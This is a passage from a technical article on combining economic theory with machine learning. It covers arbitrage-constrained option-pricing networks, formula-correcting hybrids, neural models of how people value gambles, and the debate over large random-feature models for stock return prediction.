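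where the sum runs over the hidden units and each unit has its own w, b, v, b′ and v′. The softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), looks like a call's payoff at expiry with the corner rounded off, so it is positive, rising and convex. The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1. Because every multiplier is an exponential, none can be negative, and a sum of rising convex curves is itself rising and convex. Training therefore cannot produce a negative price, a downward bend or a call that loses value with more time. The design does not guarantee the other two conditions. C/K never falls below the positive constant e^(w₀), so at very high strikes a call gets dearer as the strike rises. Nothing limits how steep the price curve can be either, so a call can get cheaper faster than the discounted rise in the strike.

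Dugas and colleagues tested the design on an artificial rule with four inputs and varied the number of training examples. They tuned the number of hidden units and the weight decay of both networks for each training set size. The table gives the results for the lowest noise level, in units of 0.0001. At all three noise levels they tried, the reported errors level off almost exactly at the noise variance, so they appear to include the noise. The last two columns show the errors with the noise variance subtracted.

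| Training examples | Plain, reported | Constrained, reported | Plain, less noise | Constrained, less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.23 | 1.43 | 2.23 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 2.49 | 1.23 | 1.49 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 1.67 | 1.12 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 1.29 | 1.07 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 400 | 1.15 | 1.04 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The plain network's reported error nearly matches the constrained network's by 400 examples, but its excess error is still about four times as large. By that second measure, it needs 200 examples to match what the constrained network achieves with 25 to 50. However, the true rule in this test was a product of softplus and sigmoid functions, which a single hidden unit of the constrained network can reproduce almost exactly. Real prices don't fit that form as closely.

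Dugas and colleagues used 43,518 S&P 500 call prices from 1988 to 1993, training and testing within each year as Garcia and Gençay had. The constrained network had a lower test error than the plain network in every year from 1989 to 1993, by margins from 4% in 1990 to 63% in 1993. In 1988 its squared error was 59% higher.

Dugas and colleagues also tested how well the two networks stayed accurate over time. They trained both on the first half of 1988 and left them unchanged. In the last quarter of that year, the plain network's typical error was 1.1% of the strike and the constrained network's was 1.4%. In the first quarter of 1989, the plain network's error rose to 5.5%, while the constrained network's rose only to 2.0%. The plain network had fitted the 1988 data more closely, including patterns that did not last.

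The constrained network's weaker fit may be partly due to its ruling out some valid price functions. Multiplying the softplus by the sigmoid forces the price curve to get steeper in S/K as T increases. No-arbitrage theory does not require this, and Black-Scholes violates it. With the share at 100, volatility at 20% and no interest, the delta of a call with a strike of 90 is 0.87 with three months left and 0.73 with a year left. The network's delta cannot fall as T increases, so it could not learn the Black-Scholes formula exactly from any number of examples. Dugas and colleagues knew this, and hoped that the lower variance would outweigh the misspecification.

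Later designs impose conditions closer to those that theory requires. In *A Risk-Neutral Neural Operator for Arbitrage-Free SPX-VIX Term Structures* (2025), the network takes the strike as an input and allows only non-negative weights on the paths from it to the price, which makes the price convex in the strike. A similar restriction makes the price rise with time to expiry. A soft constraint instead adds a penalty to the training error whenever the network's prices break a condition. According to *Derivative-Informed Operator Learning for Finance* (2026), penalties are convenient because they work with any network, but a trading desk that needs a guarantee should build the conditions into the network. Penalties can also become less effective during training, which *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) calls "constraint drift". The paper adds that built-in designs exist only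 for simple conditions such as rising or convex curves.

### Learning only the formula's error

Another kind of hybrid adds the output of a network to the price from a formula:

price = Black-Scholes price + network output

The three market prices from the earlier example were 11.19, 3.99 and 0.59, and Black-Scholes with 20% volatility gives 10.71, 3.99 and 0.95. The network therefore has to learn only the corrections, which are 0.48, 0 and −0.36. Regularisation pulls a network's output towards simple or small values, which does much less harm when the output is a correction. If it shrinks the output by 10%, a network that predicts the whole price misses the first call by 1.12, while one that predicts the correction misses by 0.05. With no data, the hybrid gives the Black-Scholes price.

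A correction that bends less sharply than the price also takes fewer examples to learn. A local fit of width h misses a smooth rule by about L·hˢ, where L measures how sharply the rule bends. The earlier derivation of the rate for smooth rules left out L. With L included, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy is proportional to L^(d/s). For two inputs and a smoothness of 2, this is L, so a correction that bends a tenth as sharply as the price needs about a tenth of the examples.

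The gain from subtracting the formula is largest close to expiry, when the price curve has an almost sharp corner at the strike. The formula reproduces that corner, so the network has little left to learn there. But if the formula's errors vary erratically from strike to strike, subtracting the formula does not make the learning problem easier, even when the errors are small.

Almeida and co-authors used a network in 2023 to correct the pricing errors of classical models, according to the literature review in *Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices* (Brini, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025). Baradel (2025), in *Constrained deep learning for pricing and hedging european options in incomplete markets*, tested the idea on hedging in a simulated market where perfect hedging was impossible because volatility and its correlation with the share price both varied. Each network produced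 a price, and the slopes of that price determined how many shares and how many units of one traded call the trader held. Training minimised the squared gain or loss at expiry. The table gives the standard deviation of that gain or loss, as a percentage of the option's Black-Scholes price.

| Option | Black-Scholes hedge | Plain network | Formula plus network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary call | 16.1 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
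| Pays the squared distance from the strike | 28.1 | 19.8 | 17.2 |
| Digital (pays 1 above the strike, otherwise 0) | 30.1 | 28.4 | 28.1 |

Both networks beat the Black-Scholes hedge, which used only the share. Adding the formula helped a little with the ordinary call, more with the squared payoff and hardly at all with the digital option. Small differences are expected when the training paths come from a simulator, because a formula helps most when examples are scarce.

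### HARP-Net

*HARP-Net* (Bhambu, Baliarsingh and colleagues, 2026) combined this kind of correction with training on real hedging results. The network starts from the Black-Scholes price calculated with each option's own implied volatility. That price already matches the market, so the goal is a better hedge. One part processes the last 20 days of data on the option, and another processes the current strike, time, interest rate and volatility. Together they produce a first correction to the price, and then two or four smaller ones.

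The final-layer weights start at zero, so the corrections are zero and the untrained network is Black-Scholes. Limits on the size of the corrections cap their total at between about 3% and 60% of the range of prices in the training data, depending on the settings. The cap applies to the price but not to its slope, which determines the hedge. Training works on the slope directly. A simulated trader sells each option at the market price, holds the number of shares given by the slope, and adjusts the holding at each observation until expiry. Training changes the weights to reduce the trader's average squared gain or loss.

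The paper's summary table gives each model's squared hedging error as a ratio to HARP-Net's, averaged over four datasets. Black-Scholes scores 1.14. The networks without a built-in formula score between 2.44 and 5.88, including 2.94 for a recurrent network called a GRU, 4.59 for an attention-based forecaster and 5.88 for a plain feed-forward network. HARP-Net's squared error is about 12% lower than that of Black-Scholes, and its typical error about 6% lower, whereas the GRU's squared error is more than twice that of Black-Scholes.

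The results for each dataset are more informative. This table shows each model's squared error divided by that of Black-Scholes, so a model beats the formula when its value is below 1. DJX options are on the Dow Jones index and XEO options are on the S&P 100.

| Dataset | Contracts | HARP-Net | GRU | Feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJX calls | 500 | 0.85 | 5.84 | 8.50 |
| DJX puts | 521 | 0.98 | 4.51 | 10.96 |
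| XEO calls | 3,596 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 2.57 |
| XEO puts | 4,224 | 0.90 | 1.25 | 2.94 |

The networks without a formula were much closer to Black-Scholes on the datasets with seven or eight times as many contracts. Scarce data would produce this pattern, but the two indices differ in other ways, and Bhambu and colleagues did not train on subsets of the larger datasets. Limited training may also have played a part. They tried 25 configurations of each network, training each for at most 40 passes through the data and stopping after three passes without improvement. That schedule favors a network that starts at Black-Scholes over one that starts from random weights. The number of weights explains little, because a linear model with 163 weights scored 4.51 and HARP-Net has about 107,000 weights.

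Most of HARP-Net's gain over Black-Scholes seems to come from the simplest part of its design, a neural network that corrects the formula's prices. Bhambu and colleagues also tested stripped-down versions, again with the full network at 1.00. Black-Scholes alone scored 1.10, and Black-Scholes with a correction from an ordinary feed-forward network scored 1.016. A statistical test for eliminating inferior models, applied to squared errors, kept Black-Scholes on all four datasets, but it also kept the GRU on three of them, so it had little power to separate the models.

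The study's results call for caution because Bhambu and colleagues split the data by contract and do not report a split by date. Calls with different strikes on the same index and the same days could therefore be in both the training and test sets, much as in the random splits that Ruf and Wang criticised. The paper also has placeholders where the start and end dates of the data should be.

It also lacks a benchmark with a simple correction to the hedge. A linear regression with a few fitted constants can adjust a hedge for the tendency of volatility to rise when share prices fall. In Ruf and Wang's *Hedging with linear regressions and neural networks* (2020), such regressions improved on Black-Scholes about as much as a network did. Such a regression might match HARP-Net's 12%.

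### Starting from simulated prices

Pretraining puts the theory into the network's starting weights. The modeller first trains the network on many prices simulated from a pricing model, then continues training on the few market prices available. Brini and colleagues cite work by Cao, Jang and Chen, each with co-authors, that used Black-Scholes prices for the first stage.

After the first stage, the network gives the same prices as the formula for the three calls: 10.71, 3.99 and 0.95. If the only market quote is 3.99 for the middle call, the network already matches it, so further training changes nothing and the 110 strike stays at about 0.95. That is above the market price of 0.59, but a network trained from scratch on one quote could give any number. Unlike the shape constraints, pretraining does not rule out any price. It makes prices close to the formula's the easiest to reach, and this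 preference weakens as the second stage gets longer.

Researchers can carry out the first stage very accurately, even for models without a pricing formula. *Extensive networks would eliminate the demand for pricing formulas* (2021) trained networks on simulated prices from such a model. Each simulated price is noisy, but a network trained on many of them averages out much of the noise. The best network was as accurate as a price computed from 13 million simulations.

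A network can even learn a pricing model without any prices. In *An Uncertainty-Aware Physics-Informed Neural Network Solution for the Black-Scholes Equation*, Kazemian, Farhani and Yazdi (2025) trained a network to satisfy the differential equation from which the Black-Scholes formula follows at 150 points, and to match the known option values at expiry and at the extremes of the share price at 256 more. For a six-month put with a strike of $45, the network's average error was about five cents compared with the formula, which anyone can calculate exactly.

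Kazemian and colleagues' second stage is more useful for market data. It restarts from the trained weights, adds a penalty for moving the weights away from them, and needs about a tenth as many rounds of training. They used it to estimate the network's uncertainty, but the same penalty could keep a pretrained network near the formula while it learns from market quotes. The penalty could be strong for a thinly traded option and weak for an index option with thousands of quotes a day.

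### Wrong formulas and plentiful data

Building a formula into a network can make its prices worse, even when the network is free to correct the formula. In Baradel's experiment with the squared payoff, the plain network's price was almost exactly right, with a mean gain of 0.05% of the option's Black-Scholes price. The formula alone lost 3.0% on average, because it assumed constant volatility and charged too little. The hybrid lost 4.5%, although a simple upward correction to its price would have removed the loss. Training did little to produce that correction, because the average loss contributed only about a fifteenth of the squared error being minimised. The rest came from the spread of outcomes, which was smaller for the hybrid than for the plain network. A trader using the hybrid would have a steadier hedge but would sell the option too cheaply.

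With enough data, a plain network may not need pricing theory built in. Brini and colleagues used about 7.4 million daily prices of S&P 500 puts from 1996 to 2022. Their network had two layers of four units and fewer than 60 weights. They found its prices essentially free of arbitrage, although nothing in the design or the training required that. A network this small can't produce many oddly shaped price curves, so its size may have mattered as much as the data. They did not compare it with a constrained network.

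Brini and colleagues tested the value of the Black-Scholes formula more directly by training each model with and without the formula's price as an extra input. They forecast the formula's volatility from the past year's returns. The random forest depended heavily on the extra input, and without it often did worse than the formula alone. The input lowered the network's average percentage error on puts with strikes below the index, but made the error vary more across test periods.

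The network was also less stable with less training data. When Brini and colleagues trained it on only the latest three years, its errors were erratic before the 2008 financial crisis, when there were far fewer options to learn from. They were not erratic when the training set also included all the earlier years. After the crisis, the network trained on three years of data consistently beat Black-Scholes, and its results were similar with and without the formula's price.

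## Predicting the value people put on gambles

The Black-Scholes formula can price an option because a trader can reproduce the option's payoff with shares and borrowed money. Traders can't do this for a one-off bet on a coin flip, so its value depends on who holds it. Economists measure this value with the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount a person would find as attractive as the gamble. If someone would trade a 50% chance of $100 for a guaranteed $42 but not for $41, their certainty equivalent is about $42.

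### Prospect theory's three constants

The simplest prediction is the gamble's expected value, the average payout over many plays, which is $50 for the coin flip. People depart from it in regular ways, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how. A cumulative version followed in 1992. For a gamble that pays a high prize H with probability p and a low prize L otherwise, neither of them a loss, a common form of that version gives the certainty equivalent CE through

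u(CE) = w(p)·u(H) + [1 − w(p)]·u(L)

u(z) = z^α

w(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

The constant α controls how quickly extra money loses its appeal. The constant γ controls how much people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and δ shifts the weight on the high prize up or down. When all three equal 1, the certainty equivalent is the expected value. The model needs more constants for losses, because people tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains.

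With the illustrative values α = 0.9, γ = 0.5 and δ = 1, a 10% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing gives w = 0.316/(0.316 + 0.949) = 0.25, where 0.316 and 0.949 are the square roots of 0.1 and 0.9. The person treats a 10% chance as if it were 25%. The utility of $100 is 100^0.9 = 63.1, and a quarter of that is 15.8. The certainty equivalent is 15.8^(1/0.9), or $21.40, more than twice the expected value of $10. For a 90% chance of $100, w is 0.75 and the certainty equivalent is $72.60, well below the expected value of $90. The same constants therefore describe someone who overvalues long shots and undervalues near-certainties. Raising δ to 1.5 increases the two certainty equivalents to $29.50 and $80.

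### Completeness and restrictiveness

A formula may fit people's answers well because it captures something about people, or because it is flexible enough to fit almost any answers. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) measures the two separately.

Completeness is the share of the achievable improvement that a model captures. The starting point is the error of the expected-value rule. The target is the error of a flexible benchmark, in this case TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables:

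completeness = (expected value's error − model's error) / (expected value's error − TabPFN's error)

Restrictiveness measures how badly a model fits made-up but reasonable data. Fudenberg and colleagues generated artificial rules for valuing gambles, subject to two conditions: the certainty equivalent lies between the two prizes, and it never falls when a prize or the chance of the higher one rises. For each of 100 such rules, they fitted every model to the exact values of some gambles and scored it on 1,000 others:

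restrictiveness = model's error / expected value's error, averaging each over the made-up rules

A model that can imitate any reasonable rule scores close to 0, and one that does no better than expected value scores 1.

The real data came from an experiment published in 2010, in which 179 people gave 4,459 valuations of 25 gambles. The table shows the results, with restrictiveness measured after fitting to 100 made-up valuations. Constants that a version does not fit stay at 1.

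| Model | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, fitting α, γ and δ | 0.976 | 0.123 |
| Prospect theory, fitting α and γ | 0.976 | 0.584 |
| Prospect theory, fitting α and δ | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Prospect theory, fitting γ only | 0.685 | 0.737 |
| Prospect theory, fitting α only | 0.249 | 0.852 |
| TabPFN | 1 (by definition) | 0.014 |

Fixing δ at 1 makes the formula no worse at predicting the real answers, but almost five times worse at matching made-up ones. One reason is that with δ = 1, w(0.5) is 0.5 whatever γ is. Fudenberg and colleagues also kept α at or below 1, so this version can never give an even chance of two prizes a value above their average. It cannot describe a made-up person who would want $70 for a coin flip worth $50 on average. The average answers in the experiment evidently did not follow that pattern.

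The formula with α and γ has the right structure because it rules out most reasonable ways of valuing gambles but keeps one very close to the way people actually value them. It fails on the made-up rules because it is misspecified for them, so more data do not help, as its restrictiveness was 0.586 with 50 gambles and 0.582 with 200. For the real answers, it is hardly misspecified.

A model is not better simply because it is more restrictive. The version with α and δ also has two constants and is less restrictive, but it captures only about a quarter of the achievable improvement. A version with γ alone does much better, because the bend in the probability weights is the feature that matters most in these data. The number of constants is therefore not enough to tell which version will predict better.

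The completeness scores do not show that the formula predicts better than a flexible method. TabPFN scored slightly higher than the formula, and a smoothing method that predicts from similar gambles scored 1.002. The test was also easy for flexible methods, because each model received the average answer to each of the 25 gambles, based on about 160 people, and then predicted other people's answers to the same gambles. A model that memorised the averages would have done well.

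Restrictiveness depends on how the synthetic data are generated. Fudenberg and colleagues repeated the exercise with rules from a quite different generator and found the same ordering. Restrictiveness was 0.498 for the version with α and γ, 0.126 for the version with all three constants, and 0.019 for TabPFN.

They also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to write a prediction program from the data. When it could run code and compare candidate models, its programs were almost as flexible as TabPFN on the made-up rules (0.025), and only 10% of them used a formula that combined one utility function with one set of probability weights. On the real valuations, all ten of its programs used such a formula, with a completeness of 0.989. So a very flexible procedure produced a small formula when the data suited one, although the model may have seen this public dataset, or papers about it,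 in training.

### Carrying a fitted model to new gambles

The advantage of a formula is easier to see when the test gambles differ from the training gambles. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) used certainty equivalents from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers, with between 72 and 8,906 answers per group. The economic models were expected utility and prospect theory. Expected utility has one constant, for the curvature of u, and takes probabilities at face value. Prospect theory has four constants here because some gambles involved losses. The flexible methods, neither of them a neural network, were random forests and kernel regression, which predicts from similar gambles.

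Within a pool, the flexible methods were slightly more accurate. Both had lower cross-validated errors than both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools. Prospect theory's typical error was on average 6% higher than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% higher.

Andrews and colleagues then fitted each model to one pool and tested it on another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs. They divided each error by the lowest error that any of the models achieved when fitted directly to the test pool. At the 5th percentile, this ratio was 1.02 for both prospect theory and the random forest, but at the 95th it was 2.62 for prospect theory and 6.42 for the random forest.

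The random forest's trouble transferring between pools came mostly from differences between gambles, because differences between people hurt every method about equally. Thirty of the pools came from a single study that took nearly the same 27 gambles to 30 countries. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis on those pools alone, the ranges of transfer error were practically the same for all the methods. On the paper's two relative measures, the gap between prospect theory and the random forest shrank but did not disappear.

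Their small example shows how this happens. Suppose the only training example is an even chance of $10 or nothing, which people value at $3. Expected utility fits this by adjusting the curvature of u, and a decision tree fits it by predicting $3 for every gamble. If people in a new pool value the same gamble at $4, both models are off by $1. In another pool, the gamble pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility predicts just under $11, but the tree still predicts $3, even though the gamble always pays at least $10.

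The forest's failures were also predictable from the gambles alone. In three of the pools, the two prizes never changed and only the probabilities varied. When the training pool was one of these three, the forest's error was about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times in the other pairs.

The number of answers in a dataset is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it. Two thousand answers about one pair of prizes contain almost no information about other prizes, and a thousand more about the same pair would not change that. A formula fitted to those answers can still make predictions for other prizes because someone built the relationship between prizes into it, but those predictions are reliable only as far as that relationship holds. Training on three pools at a time, which covers a wider range of gambles, narrowed the gap between the neural networks and the formula.

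The gap may not be the same size for neural networks. A random forest averages training outcomes, so it cannot predict a value outside their range, and the predictions of this kind of kernel regression move towards zero far from its training data. Andrews and colleagues also left both methods at their default settings, after finding that tuning them within a pool made transfer worse. Neural networks extrapolate differently, though the option-pricing networks of 1994 also hedged badly in situations that were rare in their training data.

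### Choices between gambles

Experimenters often ask people to choose between two gambles instead of valuing one, and the models predict the share of people who choose each. The evidence on how well neural networks perform is clearer for this task, with both small and large datasets.

For decades the datasets were small. A 2015 competition had only 90 choice problems, 60 for training and 30 for testing, with several rounds of choices on each. The best theory at the time was BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). It starts from the difference in expected value between the gambles and adds the results of four simple mental simulations, such as assuming the worst outcome or treating all outcomes as equally likely. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) compared BEAST with standard machine-learning methods. The last column converts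 the mean squared error into a typical error in the predicted share.

| Model, 2015 competition | Mean squared error × 100 | Typical miss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 7.39 | 27 |
| Random forest | 6.13 | 25 |
| Network given features derived from BEAST | 1.81 | 13 |
| BEAST | 0.99 | 10 |
| Competition winner (a small extension of BEAST) | 0.88 | 9 |

A network trained from scratch on 60 problems was nearly useless. Better inputs, taken from a theory, cut its error by three-quarters, but the theory alone was still more accurate.

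Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) describe a second competition in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, with 210 training problems and 60 test problems that stayed secret until the deadline. Only one of the 20 entries used no behavioural theory, and it came 16th. The winner was a hybrid that used boosted decision trees rather than a neural network. Its inputs included BEAST's predictions and 13 features based on BEAST's components.

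The organisers scored each entry by how many people one would have to watch make a choice to predict the next person's response to the same choice better than the entry did. The winning model scored about 24, and the entry without theory scored 15. The second-placed entry, a pure theory, scored 22.7, which was not significantly different from the winner's score, so machine learning had added little at this sample size.

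A formula also has to suit the task. Plonsky and colleagues tested several theories on choices that people made without feedback, the setting for which prospect theory was designed. On 48 new problems, BEAST had a mean squared error of 0.010 and the best version of prospect theory had 0.020. Adding a random forest to each theory lowered the errors only to 0.009 and 0.019. The forest had too few problems to learn from to make up for a weaker theory.

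### Ten thousand choice problems

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as any earlier dataset. They trained models on larger and larger shares of about 9,000 problems and tested them on the other 1,000 or so. They averaged the results over 50 runs.

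The models ranged from pure formulas to an unconstrained network, with hybrids in between. In the simplest hybrid, a network learns the utility function u, but the model still multiplies each prize's utility by its probability and adds the products. The next hybrid also learns the probability weights. In a less constrained model, a network can value each gamble in any way that does not depend on the other gamble. The unconstrained network receives both gambles and predicts the share directly.

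On up to a few hundred problems, the scale of earlier research, human-written theories generally beat the learned models, and BEAST was the best. With about a quarter of the data, or somewhat over 2,000 problems, the learned utility function beat every utility function that theorists had proposed. When the probability weights were learned too, a fifth of the data was enough. The crossover for these hybrids therefore fell somewhere between a few hundred and about 2,000 problems. More flexible models needed more data but were more accurate in the end.

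With all the data, the model with a learned utility function predicted the majority's choice in 81.4% of problems. Adding learned probability weights raised this to 82.3%, and the unconstrained network reached 84.8%. The largest drop in error came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other, which neither expected utility nor prospect theory allows. A few hundred problems could not have exposed this misspecification in the two theories. None of 21 other well-known theories predicted better than prospect theory on the full dataset.

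More data also changed how the theories ranked against each other. Cumulative prospect theory beat original prospect theory on small samples but fell slightly behind it on large ones. Peterson and colleagues suggest that limited data may have kept psychological theories simple.

They then used prospect theory's failures to design a hybrid model called a mixture of theories. It learns two utility functions and two sets of probability weights, and small neural networks set the mix for each problem. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model instead predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the better gamble. The hybrid predicted choices on new problems as well as the unconstrained network did, with less training data, and its predictions matched the majority's choice in 84.2% of problems. One of its utility functions treats gains and losses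 alike, and the other weighs losses more heavily, as prospect theory does.

Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, note that a theory-based model reaches an unconstrained network's accuracy with less data if the model's assumptions match what the network would learn. But the mixture's designers knew which assumptions to make only because they had first trained the unconstrained network on thousands of problems.

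### Pretraining on a theory's choices

Bourgin and colleagues taught a network the theory before training it on human data. They generated about 100,000 new choice problems like those in the 2015 competition, used BEAST to predict the share of people choosing each gamble, and trained the network on these predictions. They then trained it further on the 60 real problems, in very small steps to preserve what it had learned. Its mean squared error on the 30 test problems was 0.0053, compared with 0.0099 for BEAST and 0.0739 for the network trained from scratch. On the 2018 competition data, the error was 0.0048 for a network pretrained in the same way, 0.0057 for the winner and 0.0070 for an updated BEAST.

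These margins may be unreliable. Thirty test problems are very few, and Bourgin and colleagues showed that BEAST's measured error varied widely even between samples of 210 problems. They also chose the network's design from about 20,000 settings, partly by its results on the datasets in the paper, so the test problems may have influenced the choice.

Their larger experiment is more convincing. It used 13,006 problems, an earlier and bigger version of the dataset in the 2021 study, with 80% for training and 20% for validation. They trained the same network design with and without pretraining on different shares of the training problems:

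| Human choice problems used for training | Reduction in mean squared error from pretraining |
|---|---|
| about 100 | 0.023 (from 0.039 to 0.016) |
| about 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| about 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| about 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| about 10,400 | 0.00002 (from 0.00947 to 0.00945) |

The inductive bias from the theory improved predictions greatly with 100 problems and hardly at all with 10,000. With about 400 problems, the pretrained network's error was 0.0138, slightly lower than a random forest's with all 10,400. These errors include chance variation from averaging only about 16 people per problem, so the excess errors are smaller.

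Data are scarcest when the goal is to predict one person's choices. Peterson and colleagues took the mixture of theories, already trained on everyone's choices, and adjusted it to each participant. Its mean squared error on the participant's other choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best formula version of prospect theory treated in the same way. The other participants' data served the same purpose here as BEAST's predictions had before.

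Networks have since done well on related tasks. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) trained them on people's choices in more than 2,400 matrix games, in which two players choose at the same time and each player's payoff depends on both choices. The networks predicted these choices more accurately than existing theories. The results for TabPFN suggest that pretraining may not need a psychological theory, since its developers used generic synthetic tables. Given 50 made-up valuations, TabPFN predicted the values of 1,000 new gambles with less than 2% of the expected-value rule's squared error. But those 50 valuations had none of the noise in real answers. When TabPFN was tested on real answers, it only had to predict the values of gambles it had already been given.

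## Predicting the stock market from twelve months of data

The network of Bourgin and colleagues could learn from only 60 real choice problems because it had been pretrained on a psychological theory. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) reported success with 12 training examples, no pretraining and up to 12,000 coefficients. The task was to predict the monthly return on the US stock market, where models fitted to decades of data have mostly failed. The *Journal of Finance* published the paper in 2024, and economists are still arguing about it.

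### Twelve thousand random features

The inputs were 15 variables that economists have long tried as predictors, including dividends relative to share prices, interest rates, inflation and the previous month's market return. Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch concluded in 2008 that models built on such variables would not have helped an investor. Kelly and colleagues fitted a new model every month from the 1930s to 2020, using only the previous 12 months of data in their main tests.

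The model multiplies each of the 15 variables by a random weight, adds up the results and takes both the sine and the cosine of the sum, so 6,000 sets of weights give 12,000 features. This is a neural network with one hidden layer in which the first-layer weights stay random and only the output weights are fitted. The output weights are the coefficients of a linear regression on the features, and Kelly and colleagues fitted them by ridge regression, with a penalty of strength z on the squared coefficients.

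A simulated investor then held an amount of the market proportional to each forecast. The Sharpe ratio is the strategy's average return above cash divided by its standard deviation, annualized here. The information ratio is the same calculation for the part of the return that holding the market does not explain. The table gives the results for 12-month training windows, along with R², the share of the variation in returns that the forecasts explain.

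| Model | R² | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 variables, no penalty | −9,764% | −0.11 | −0.16 |
| 15 variables, z = 1,000 | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 12,000 features, z = 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 |

An information ratio of 0.31 over 90 years has a t-statistic of 2.9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The penalty mattered far more than the features. With 12 months of data, a penalised regression on the 15 raw variables had almost the same Sharpe and information ratios as the large model. The two strategies still differed, since the large model had an information ratio of 0.26 measured against the smaller one. The large model was further ahead with longer windows, at 0.25 against 0.10 for 60 months and 0.24 against 0.13 for 120 months.

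When Kelly and colleagues varied the number of features from 2 to 12,000, the Sharpe ratio of lightly penalised models dipped near 12 features, but otherwise the ratio generally rose as features were added. The largest model cut its holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the sample. Its average return after 1975 was about half its earlier average. In *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) found that larger models brought the same benefit in every asset class they studied, even with fewer than twenty observations.

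### More coefficients than examples

Suppose a model has one training example, in which every input equals 1 and the outcome is 2. With one input, the coefficient has to be 2. With two inputs, any pair of coefficients that adds up to 2 fits perfectly, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is 1 and 1. With 100 inputs, the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squares gives each input a coefficient of 0.02, and the sum falls from 4 with one input to 0.04. It falls because adding coefficients enlarges the set of perfect fits, so the smallest of them gets smaller. If the outcome was pure noise, the fit with 100 small coefficients causes much less error on a new example, because the errors from the individual coefficients mostly cancel. *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) gives this as the reason that very large models can work.

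For independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1, the smallest-norm fit of a model with p coefficients to n examples has

excess error = ‖β‖²(1 − n/p) + σ²n / (p − n − 1)

where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared true coefficients, σ² is the noise variance and p exceeds n + 1. The training inputs span only n of the p possible directions, and the fit is zero in all the others. On average it therefore misses a share 1 − n/p of the signal, which is the first term. The second term is the estimation variance, which explodes when p is just above n and shrinks as the noise spreads over more coefficients. It mirrors the least-squares formula for p below n.

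The next table applies both formulas to 100 examples with a noise variance of 1. The true rule has 400 equally important inputs, whose squared coefficients add up to 4. The modeller uses only the first p of them, so the omitted ones act as extra noise. The last row also includes 3,600 irrelevant inputs. Always predicting zero would give an excess error of 4. The right-hand column uses a large-sample approximation for the ridge penalty that minimizes out-of-sample error.

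| Coefficients | No penalty | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.21 | 3.99 |
| 50 | 8.09 | 3.92 |
| 90 | 44.1 | 3.85 |
| 110 | 46.3 | 3.81 |
| 200 | 6.03 | 3.65 |
| 400 | 3.33 | 3.24 |
| 4,000 | 3.93 | 3.92 |

The middle column shows a form of double descent. Usually the error falls, rises to a peak where the number of coefficients equals the number of examples, and falls again. Here the signal is spread so thinly that the error doesn't fall before the peak. The model with all 400 relevant inputs still predicts better than every smaller one, although it fits the training noise perfectly. A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak, and then each added batch of relevant inputs lowers the error.

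In the last row, the error settles for a different reason. As irrelevant inputs accumulate, the smallest-norm fit shrinks towards zero, so its error approaches that of always predicting zero. A falling error past the peak can therefore mean either that the model is capturing more of the signal or only that its forecasts are getting smaller.

Investors care about more than squared error. If a model's forecasts are all ten times too large, its R² is very poor, but a strategy that follows them has the same Sharpe ratio as if they were the right size. This is how Kelly and colleagues can report profitable strategies from models with negative R². They also proved, for large samples and under simplifying assumptions, that the expected Sharpe ratio keeps rising with the number of features (P) if the penalty is right. In October 2025, after several critiques, Kelly was still advising analysts to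 use "the largest P you can compute".

### Where the twelve weights come from

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts this theory but denies that it explains the stock market results. His argument starts from the algebra of the smallest-norm fit. Let Z be the table of training features, with 12 rows and 12,000 columns, r the 12 training returns and z the current month's features. The coefficients are Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹r, so the forecast is

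forecast = wᵀr, where w = (ZZᵀ)⁻¹Zz

The forecast is a weighted sum of the last 12 returns. The 12 weights in w depend only on the features, not on the returns.

The entries of ZZᵀ and Zz measure how similar the features of two months are. With thousands of random features, these similarities settle down to a simple function of the original 15 variables. With the settings that Kelly and colleagues used, it is

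similarity = exp(−2d²)

where d is the distance between the two months' values of the variables. The model's 12,000 coefficients therefore do nothing that 78 distances, one for each pair among 13 months, could not do. (Kelly and colleagues also rescaled the features within each window, which complicates the formula. Nagel's adjusted version gave forecasts with a correlation of 0.93 with the originals.)

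If the training window were a single month, the forecast would be that month's return times its similarity to the current month. If the market had risen 3% that month, a d² of 0.1 would give a similarity of 0.82 and a forecast of 2.5%, while a d² of 1 would give a similarity of 0.14 and a forecast of 0.4%.

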